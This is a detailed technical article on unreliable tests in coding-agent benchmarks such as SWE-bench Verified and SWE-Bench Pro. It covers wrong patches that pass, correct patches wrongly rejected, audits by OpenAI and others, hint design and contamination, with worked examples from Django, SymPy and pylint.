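Builders can look for bad tests by running each new one on several correct solutions written by different people. If a few unusual solutions fail, they may have missed a special case. If a large group of similar solutions fails, either they share a bug or the test is unfair. The solutions should also be fast. Luo and colleagues found that they had discarded good tests because slow correct solutions timed out on difficult but valid inputs. They settled on eight solutions per problem, chosen at random from the fastest.

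## When a real project's tests accept wrong fixes

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests were each confirming one fix and had no reason to anticipate mistakes in other people's fixes. Such tests can miss a wrong fix because they never run the code it broke, or because they run that code without checking the behaviour that went wrong.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer edited. This partly explains the first problem, because a fix that breaks something tested in another file can still pass. In one Django task, an agent called CodeStory had to make the software use an old format for session data under a certain setting. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed another of Django's own tests, apparently because the new encoding function did not match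 the existing decoding function.

Running more of the code doesn't solve the second problem. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data, and the test uses data with gaps in both x and y. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's patch that removes the gaps from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes the test but fails on data with gaps only in x.

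Researchers met the same problem in earlier systems that repaired bugs automatically. Wang and colleagues cite one study in which only 11 of 84 passing repairs were correct, and another in which most passing repairs amounted to deleting the faulty feature. These figures may not apply to agents on SWE-bench, because the earlier systems had access to the tests while searching for a repair and the agents don't.

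### A fix that removes a safety check

The mathematics library SymPy has a class called `Point2D` for points in a plane, and it refuses imaginary coordinates. Users can also turn off automatic evaluation, so that SymPy leaves expressions as they were written. The issue behind the task sympy-22714 reports that with evaluation off, SymPy rejects even the point (1, 2) because of "imaginary coordinates". The old code raises this error whenever the following expression is true:

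```
any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords)
```

`im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number it is normally 0, which Python treats as false. With evaluation off, `im(a)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true for every coordinate. The gold patch replaces `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which correctly checks whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory left the faulty expression unchanged and put the whole check under a new condition, `if evaluate:`.

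The patch makes the point (1, 2) work and passes the benchmark's tests. But the check never runs when evaluation is off, so SymPy also accepts the point (i, 1), which it used to reject. An additional test exposes the mistake by creating that point and checking that SymPy raises an error.

The extra test is fair, although the issue doesn't specify how to handle imaginary points. SymPy already rejected them, and a user who reports that a check wrongly rejects valid input isn't asking the developers to remove the check.

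### How many passing patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had approved. The patches came from three agents that each solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks.

The researchers first ran all of each project's test files on the agent's patch and on the gold patch, looking for tests that only the gold patch passed. They repeated those tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding style. By this measure, which required no new tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

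They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to find differences that the existing tests miss. It traces which functions lead to the changed code when the project's tests run, and selects up to ten that the tests call directly. For each function, it gives GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both patches and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of 133 sampled patches, while two general-purpose test generators found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests.

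PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, as in the SymPy example. Another six fixed the problem only for some inputs. Two of the four correct patches differed from the gold patch only because the original developer had also made an unrelated change. The other two differed only on invalid inputs, for which the project doesn't define a result.

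The uncertain patches mostly involved details that the issue did not specify. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object for later use. The gold patch keeps the figure's drawing surface available after loading, while CodeStory's patch leaves it empty. The person who filed the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so the inspectors could not say whether an empty drawing surface was acceptable.

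The paper's overall estimate combines the inspection with the full test run. If the sample is typical, 22/77 × 260, or about 74, of the patches with different behaviour are wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the full tests without being among the 260. The total is then

(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 97 / 877 ≈ 11%

The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total, so 97 wrong patches would inflate the average score by about 6.5 points. The paper gives 6.2 points in its abstract and 6.4 in its body. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty from inspecting only 77 patches. With a sample of that size, the share of wrong patches could be anywhere from about 9% to 14%.

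The 51 uncertain patches could affect the estimate more, because it counts all of them as correct. If they were all wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. The 11% is best read as the share of patches that a careful inspector could show to be wrong.

### Adding tests to the benchmark

Inspecting patches one by one has to be repeated for every new agent. A benchmark's maintainers can instead add tests that every later patch must pass. EvalPlus did this for HumanEval by altering the inputs to single functions, but a test for a large project must also target the right place in the code and often needs a lot of setup.

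UTBoost uses GPT-4o to find a suitable place for the test and write it. Two people then reviewed every case in which an agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and on those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. They also found faults in the program that reads the test results. When Django printed a test's name on one line and its description on the next, the program recorded the description as the name. Correcting such faults showed that 79 accepted patches on Verified had failed. Together, the added tests and the corrected program removed 169 accepted patches on Verified and another 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that overlaps with Verified.

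Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found far more. Their system uses GPT-5 and works in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests don't reach. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests that include unusual cases. It then reviews these tests and loosens any that depend too closely on the gold patch. Next, the system finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. It records which of these lines the new tests run, and GPT-5 writes more tests for the rest.

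The second stage looks for behaviour that the tests run but don't check. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, which are copies of the gold patch altered to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. In one task's data format, the word "NO" marks a missing value and can be written in any mix of capitals and small letters. A mutant that recognised only "NO" and "no" passed the tests, although it would fail on "No". A majority of three model verdicts decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes the current tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it.

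The effect grew as the system added tests. A task counts as strengthened if at least one patch that had passed before now fails.

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first set | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With the rest of the first stage | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With the second stage | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from having a strong model write more tests. Aiming tests at unreached lines added only eight tasks, and aiming them at mutants added 53. This fits the evidence from HumanEval that mutants are a better guide to missing tests than coverage.

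Yu and colleagues ran the full set of tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and strengthened 50.2% of the tasks. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. All 30 agents changed rank, although many had started less than a point apart. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

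They also tried 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent had solved only 45.9% of the tasks. The new tests strengthened 64.7% of this sample and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily have stricter tests. The 64.7% isn't directly comparable to the Verified figure. The Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had solved, while the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks, and a task that nobody has solved can't count as strengthened. Pro also had only 13 agents, so there were fewer patches for the new tests to catch.

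### When a stronger test asks for too much

The paper's main example is django-10973. Django has a command that opens `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program, and passes it the database password. The issue asks developers to simplify this code by starting `psql` with Python's `subprocess.run` and putting the password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. The gold patch contains this line:

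```
subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Many agents left out the conversion to text, `str()`:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

Both versions work if the password is text, and the original test uses the password "secret". SWE-ABS added a test with the number 123456 as the password. Python requires environment variables to be text, so the second version fails. The new test rejected 25 patches that had passed before.

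The issue is a request for a simpler way to pass the password, not for Django to accept new kinds of password. The agents also didn't break anything that used to work. Django's previous code prepared the password with a text operation that numbers don't support, so a numeric password would have crashed it too. The test has some justification, because someone could write a numeric password in Django's settings and forget the quotation marks, and the gold patch would handle that. But unlike the SymPy test, which protects existing behaviour, this test requires an improvement that the original developer happened to make.

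*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. A patch has to do what the task description states, but it doesn't have to copy incidental choices in the gold patch. Between the two are requirements that a reader might infer. TestJack enforces these only if at least half of the models meet them without being told. If the 25 rejected patches all came from the 30 agents in the study, at most five other agents could have solved this task. Applied to agents, the rule would then count the conversion as too unclear to enforce. The 25 patches are less robust than the gold patch, but it is hard to call them wrong.

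Other rejections are much easier to defend. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, an agent changed how Sphinx prints Python expressions that use tuples (fixed lists of values). Its patch turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python.

### How well SWE-ABS checks its own tests

SWE-ABS has safeguards against unfair tests. The gold patch has to pass every new test. When GPT-5 reviews its tests in the first stage, it looks for exact error messages and required orderings that aren't in the issue. In one case, it replaced a test for a complete error message with a check for a few key words and the names of the relevant columns. In the second stage, GPT-5 loosens any test that rejects a mutant judged to behave exactly like the gold patch.

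The last safeguard is probably weak. These harmless mutants appear when GPT-5 tries to introduce a fault and fails, so they may be almost identical to the gold patch. In an example from the paper, the only difference is a missing comment. A test that accepts such a mutant could still reject a correct fix that takes a different approach.

Yu and colleagues then inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks still had tests tied to details of the gold patch. One of these tasks came from pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The original developer had fixed the crash and also limited the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test required this limit, although the issue doesn't mention it. The researchers revised or removed the tests tied to the gold patch before calculating their main results.

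They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which the paper doesn't measure. In a separate check, two researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake. They labeled 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, and divided the other 18 among smaller groups. They classified a patch for django-10973, for example, as a type mismatch. There was no category for correct patches, so this check could not show how often the tests had rejected one.

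The 53 tasks with repaired tests made up about a tenth of all tasks but produced 501 rejections, almost a quarter of all rejections. Without these tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total, and lowered scores by an average of 11.2 points. The 53 tasks' original tests may have been unusually weak, or some of the repaired tests may still be too strict.

An outside comparison by Yao and colleagues also suggests caution about SWE-ABS. They ran it on three newer benchmarks, where it rejected 248 passing attempts, and their own audit, TestJack, agreed with only about half of these rejections. TestJack examines each passing patch separately. One AI agent looks for violations of the task description and writes tests to demonstrate them, which the gold patch must pass. A second agent then checks that the description really requires the tested behaviour. Some of the disagreement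 may be due to faults TestJack missed, and the rate of agreement could be different on Verified.

A better check would use correct patches that really differ from the gold patch. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides a pool of correct and incorrect patches for each task, and judges a set of generated tests by whether it accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best main configuration's tests failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch for 59% of tasks, but also judged every sampled patch correctly for only 9%. However, the labels come from each benchmark's official tests, so the pools may contain some of the same errors researchers want to find.

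### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Passing patches on Verified | Share counted as wrong | Reason for counting a patch as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, full tests | 877 | 7.8% | It fails one of the project's own tests |
| Wang and colleagues, overall estimate | 877 | 11% | It fails those tests, or an inspector is certain it is wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 19.8% | It fails a test that the gold patch passes |
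| Yao and colleagues | 805 | 7.6% | It violates the task description, according to an AI audit |

The 11% and 20% estimates differ mainly in how they treat doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as correct if they could not tell whether it was, while SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it fails any new test. If Wang and colleagues had counted every patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the gold patch or failed the full tests, their figure would have been about 32%. The SWE-ABS figure falls between 11% and 32%, as one would expect from a system that removes some unfair tests automatically but doesn't have a person judge each rejected patch.

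The studies also tested different patches with different tools. The agents in the SWE-ABS study had solved 70% to 79% of the tasks, so their patches covered more of the difficult ones. PatchDiff used a small model to write tests for each patch, while SWE-ABS used a much stronger model to write one set of tests per task. The model affects the result. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, SWE-ABS lowered scores by 19.4 points with GPT-5 and by 15.9 points with the open model GLM-4.7.

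TestJack's lower figure comes from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stricter standard of proof. Yao and colleagues ran only that model on Verified, so an unstated requirement that it consistently missed would not have counted against it. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the descriptions list more requirements, the same method showed that 29.2% of the model's passing patches were wrong.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that around a tenth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are demonstrably wrong, and that the 20% figure reflects a stricter standard that unfairly rejects some patches. Subtracting either share from a published score doesn't give the agent's true score, because the original tests also reject correct patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates that 23% of the Verified tasks have tests that require details the issue doesn't specify.

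## When tests reject correct programs

A false reject is harder to prove than a false accept. A single input on which a passing program misbehaves is enough to prove a false accept. To prove a false reject, someone has to compare the failing program with the task description and decide whether it is correct, because running it again shows only that it fails. Aggarwal and Hu point to this difficulty and note that most known false rejects come from experts reading tasks one at a time.

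Most unfair tests have one of two faults. Narrow tests, as OpenAI calls them, require a particular implementation, such as a function with a certain name, and reject programs that do the same job differently. Wide tests check behaviour that isn't in the task description, and reject programs that meet all of its requirements.

A test can be hidden and still be fair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements. If a program must read any valid JSON file, a hidden test may use a JSON file the agent has never seen. But if the description lists only JSON and CSV, a hidden test that uses YAML adds a requirement.

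### A function name that the task never mentions

Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue behind the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value should have. For example, the user would like the hint `a: str`, which marks `a` as text, to appear in the diagram as something like `a : String`.

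The developer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. One of the test files imports it by name:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent could just as well extend an existing function or choose another name. Its diagrams would be right, but Python would stop with an error at the test file's import line because `get_annotation` doesn't exist. None of the tests in that file would run, including any unrelated to type hints. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove such tasks automatically when they built SWE-bench, but this one remained in the benchmark.

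### Tests for three issues, a description of one

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers `x` such that `xⁿ` and `a` leave the same remainder when divided by `p`. In the call `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, `a` is a multiple of 17, so `x = 0` is a solution, but the function failed to return it. A user's report of this bug is the entire description of the task sympy-18199.

The pull request that added the missing zero also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not a prime number. Its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often add the missing zero correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

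A test can fairly check something the issue doesn't mention if it protects existing behaviour, as the extra test for `Point2D` did. But it is unfair to test for the contents of two other bug reports, because nobody can guess them.

To fix the pylint task, the benchmark's builders could give the function's name in the description or have the tests check the finished diagram. To fix the SymPy task, they would have to add the other two issues to the description or remove the tests for them.

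### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks had all passed OpenAI's screening in 2024. The audit focused on 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
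|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious problem confirmed | 56 | 40.6% |

The audit therefore found 82 flawed tasks, or 59.4% of those it covered. This means at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, but the audit did not cover 362 of them. The 59.4% rate may not hold for those 362 because, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the audited tasks are a selected hard subset, and unfair tests are one of the things that make a task hard.

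Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the descriptions and tests for all 500 tasks without seeing the gold patches. For each task, each model was asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged the 117 tasks for which both models answered no, which gives their estimate of 23%.

They first tried the method on tasks that earlier audits and agents' results had marked as unfair or fine. The two models flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fine ones. Correcting the 23% for both kinds of error changes it by less than a percentage point, because the missed tasks and the false alarms nearly cancel out. But the tasks in this trial were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

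The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best published agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. False alarms alone would produce a rate of about 5%. These easy tasks therefore probably contain few tests that reject agents' correct work, and it would be a mistake to apply the 59.4% figure to them.

Even 82 flawed tasks matter when scores are near the top of the scale. If no program could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 points for improvement. The actual limit is somewhat higher because a model can guess an unstated detail or remember it from training.

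### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in July 2026. Leading models' scores on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

The 286 tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that would settle an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

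The faults fell into four main categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are new names for narrow and wide tests. The third is low-coverage tests, which barely check the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. The fourth is misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. In one task with a misleading prompt, the agent had to convert entries in a table of contents to text. The description's examples had one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the examples exactly would fail.

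The table compares the two reviews, with some percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | About 30 (4.1%) | About 69 (9.4%) |
| Mainly other faults | About 170 | About 180 |

OpenAI's summary estimate of about 30% mixes both kinds of error because it includes low-coverage tests, which cause false accepts. If those tests are left out, the two reviews differ by only about ten tasks, and roughly 24% of the benchmark has faults that could make a correct program fail. Most of the disagreement over the total was therefore about tests that were too weak.

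The reviewers also disagreed about individual tasks. When the agent-assisted review had assigned a category, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74% of the time, and the engineers more often found several faults in one task. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 tasks, but they counted only 249 as broken, presumably because they considered the problems in the other 37 too mild or too doubtful.

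A model can sometimes pass a task even when the task has faults that could cause correct programs to fail. About 170 tasks have such faults, but the best model, with a score of 80.3%, left only 144 tasks unsolved. It must therefore have passed at least two dozen of the faulty tasks, either because its solutions happened to match the tests or because it had information about what they required.

### What the first filter could have missed

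The audit did not review the 445 unflagged tasks in depth, so it would have missed any fault that the filter overlooked. The filter relied partly on models' failed attempts, but a test that accepts incomplete work may produce no failures. Failed attempts also won't reveal a narrow test if every model tried happens to choose the required name. If 5% of the unflagged tasks were broken, the total would rise by 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

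The engineers also knew that they were reviewing suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would have helped with both problems, by showing how many broken tasks the filter missed and how often reviewers judged a task broken when the filter had passed it.

Other audits give roughly similar figures. A programmer who independently audited the whole benchmark estimated on an online forum that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The top of that range matches the 24% left after removing low-coverage tests from the two reviews. The bottom is also plausible, since "unsolvable" is a stricter standard than "broken".

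Aggarwal and Hu flagged 258 of the same tasks, or 35%. Their method counts a task as unfair if its tests would reject even one reasonable fix, and their models couldn't search the project for conventions that might settle an unspecified detail. But the models also missed 22% of the Pro tasks already known to have narrow tests. Without a set of Pro tasks known to be fair, we can't tell how many of the 258 flags are false alarms.

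After the July audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro it had made five months earlier. It now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting tests written for another purpose.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

Aggarwal and Hu also checked their flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. They collected 2,186 patches from the 30 best published agents, covering 108 flagged tasks. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no regression tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the description left open. The new tests still had to fail on the old code and accept both the gold patch and the other patches that had passed before.

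With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the patches, or 61%, passed. Some of these were clearly correct. In django-11790, the username field on a login page had lost its length limit in the page's HTML. The original test required Django to store the limit as the number 255, but many agents' patches stored it as the text "255", which produces the same HTML.

But loosening any test also lets more wrong programs pass. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. After this change, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. Most of them came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason.

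In pylint-4661, the original test was unfair and the loosened one is too weak. A user asked that pylint stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test required a different folder, meant for temporary files, and none of the 30 agents passed it. All 30 passed the loosened test, but it accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its path, including `/tmp/pylint`, though nothing in the issue supports that location.

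If every newly accepted patch were correct, each agent would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. These gains are upper limits. A typical agent in this group had solved about 370 tasks, and it would lose 37 if a tenth of its accepted patches were wrong, as the previous section estimated. The two errors could therefore nearly cancel in the published total.

### Rankings and absolute scores

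If unfair tests make every model fail the same number of additional tasks, they lower the scores without changing the ranking. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined how far this is true of SWE-Milestone, a benchmark whose tasks are called milestones. A program checked every name, file path and exact text that the tests depend on. In 25 of the 98 milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the description doesn't state and that an agent could not work out.

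Ding then compared build units, which are groups of code compiled together. Units whose tests depend on such a name or path failed in 80.6% of the 35 published runs, while comparable units whose tests don't failed in 48.4%. The hidden names may not explain the whole difference, because the affected units could also have been harder in other ways. In a more direct test of the mechanism, Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution, and the unit's tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

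Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but left the overall ranking of agents largely intact. Those tests had favoured agents that reproduced the names the original developers had used.

In Aggarwal and Hu's results, 28 of the 30 agents would change rank if all the newly accepted patches counted as correct, one of them by ten places. The overall order would change much less, with a correlation of about 0.87 between the old and new ranks, where 1 would mean no change. Only 43 tasks separated the first agent from the last, and many agents were tied or one task apart, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

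Comparisons between individual systems were less reliable. The JoyCode agent had solved 373 tasks, 14 more than GPT-5.2 running in a simple agent program. If the extra patches counted as correct, JoyCode would have 406 and GPT-5.2 would have 419. JoyCode's lead of almost 3 percentage points would become a deficit of similar size, though some of the extra patches are probably wrong.

A made-up example shows when the order is likely to hold. Suppose model A can solve 80% of fair tasks and model B can solve 70%, and a quarter of the benchmark's tasks have unfair tests. If neither model passes any of the unfair tasks, A scores 60% and B scores 52.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but A is still ahead. Now suppose B often chooses the same names as the original developers, and so passes 40% of the unfair tasks. This adds 10 points to its score, and B leads with 62.5% to A's 60%.

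Unfair tests that no model can pass do limited damage to a ranking, though they waste tasks and shrink the gaps between models' scores. Tests that some models pass for reasons unrelated to skill can do more damage, especially when two models are close. Both kinds make absolute scores unreliable, so a claim such as "this model can fix 60% of real bugs" could be badly wrong even if the model's rank is correct.

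### Stating the names that the tests use

The most direct remedy for a hidden name is to put it in the description, but a benchmark's builders can easily reveal too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes experiments with different amounts of help and recommends listing only names that the new code defines and the new tests use, or the reverse. Each entry gives the name, whether it belongs to a function, class, variable or file, which file it goes in, and, for a function, what inputs it takes.

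One SWE-Bench Pro task is to add language and region detection to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The recommended hint gives the new function's name, `get_best_parsable_locale`, its file and its two inputs. A fuller hint, written by a language model that had seen the gold patch, is 13 times as long. It also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, revealing much of the solution.

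The researchers tried several kinds of hints on 68 Pro tasks whose solutions and tests shared new names.

| Information given | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Names only | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Names, types, files and inputs | 73.5% | 29.4% |

The names alone did not help GPT-5.6 Luna, but with the complete recommended hint it solved 12 more tasks than with no hint. Each model made only one attempt per task, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. Adding descriptions of what the functions do raised DeepSeek's score to 72.1% in one layout but left it at 27.9% in another. It is therefore unclear how much the descriptions help, but they make the test easier in a way that its builders may not want.

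Listing just a few names gave a strong model most of the benefit. In a larger group of 131 Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 77 without hints. It solved 91 with the recommended method, which revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, and 95 with the most generous method, which revealed 17.2. The weaker models gained more from the longer lists.

Some benchmark builders also remove information from task descriptions. In 56 of the 202 tasks in *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, an AI auditor blanked out parts that hinted at the implementation.

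A list of names doesn't help when the missing detail is a value. In django-16667, Django crashes when someone enters an extremely large year in a date form. The tests require the function that reads the form to return the text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A fix that returned the submitted values, as Django already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the tests. The builders would have to state the value or accept any sensible result. Names don't help with sympy-18199 either, because its tests cover work that wasn't requested.

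### Trying several correct solutions

A reference solution can't reveal an unfair test if it shares the test's assumptions. *SETA* (2026) gives an example from a set of machine-written tasks. The task was to write a script that archives some folders and produces a JSON report. The task description explained in words what the report should contain, but the tests required four exact strings that the description didn't give. GPT-5.4 made five attempts and failed the same two tests every time. The reference solution passed because the AI agent that wrote it also wrote the tests.

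*SETA* also reports asking the agent to check its own descriptions for ambiguity, which consistently failed because the agent treated its own conventions as obvious. The paper concludes from five failed attempts that the tests were at fault. Repeated failures are a good reason to inspect a test, but they don't prove it wrong, since one model can make the same mistake in all five attempts. The text missing from the description is stronger evidence that the tests were at fault.

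*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a process in which one author writes the tests and another writes the reference solution, both from the same specification and in separate workspaces. If the reference solution passes the tests, either the specification gave the solution's author enough information or the two authors made the same guess. Four models then attempt the task, and human reviewers examine their attempts to find faults in the task that the reference solution didn't expose.

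Tests written by models need particular care because they can reject correct programs. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write checks that follow a written specification. For each feature, it includes a program that violates the specification and several correct programs that differ from the reference program. None of the four agents tested succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. They failed mainly because their checks required things the specification didn't and copied details of the reference program, which the agents had seen.

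When a correct solution fails, researchers can repair the test and grade the solution again. In one *Longtail-SWE* task, the tests required the program to convert a description from a list of characters to another text format before storing it, although the task never asked for this. After the researchers removed that requirement, three patches by Claude Opus passed. In another task, they made the tests stricter. The agent had to remove several kinds of error, but the tests checked for only some of them and accepted an incomplete patch. Reviewers who look only for unfair tests would miss tests that are too lenient.

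Careful review seems to produce fairer tests. *SWE-sweep* (2026) used language models to reject tasks whose tests were too specific, such as those that required the exact wording of an error message that wasn't part of the project's established behaviour. Four people then examined 50 of the finished tasks, and at least three of the four approved the tests for each task. This result is still consistent with unfair tests in up to about 6% of all the finished tasks.

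Ding found a similar pattern across four more benchmarks. Tests depended on unstated details in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by language models. Almost no tasks had this problem where the builders had screened them or written them to match their tests.

### Publishing the audit with the score

Repairing a benchmark takes time, and people keep quoting scores from the unrepaired version. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that records how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to keep solutions out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than others, the leaderboard should also give a separate score for those tasks.

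Ganhotra describes an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director has no way of knowing that some tasks required details missing from their descriptions. A second score on only the sound tasks would show whether the model's advantage depended on the faulty ones.

The most useful part of an audit trail is a verdict on every task. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits but not its labels for individual tasks. Other researchers therefore can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score, or check whether different audits found the same tasks broken. By contrast, Aggarwal and Hu were able to use the reviewers' ratings from the 2024 screening to measure how often their own method was right.

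Expert reviews are expensive, but an automatic first pass no longer is. The model calls for Aggarwal and Hu's entire study cost $138, including the judgments on all 1,231 Verified and public Pro tasks. Benchmark maintainers could afford to repeat such a check with every release, then have experts review the tasks it flags and a random sample of the rest.

Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, without explaining what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them. A company that keeps its tasks secret could still publish how many there are, how they were reviewed and what share the reviewers rejected.

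## Passing from memory or by copying the fix

A score can be too high even when every test is sound, because tests check whether a program works, not where it came from. A model may have seen the solution in training (contamination). The task description may give away the solution, or an agent may find it online during the run. A copied solution is usually correct, so stricter tests would accept it too.

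SWE-bench and its successors are especially vulnerable to memorization and copying because their tasks are old bugs in public projects. Anyone can read the fixes, including the companies that collect training data and the agents that attempt the tasks.

### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the parameter did first appear in Django 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned from Django's release notes. Release notes are ordinary documentation, so a model can pass an unfair test this way without having seen the benchmark.

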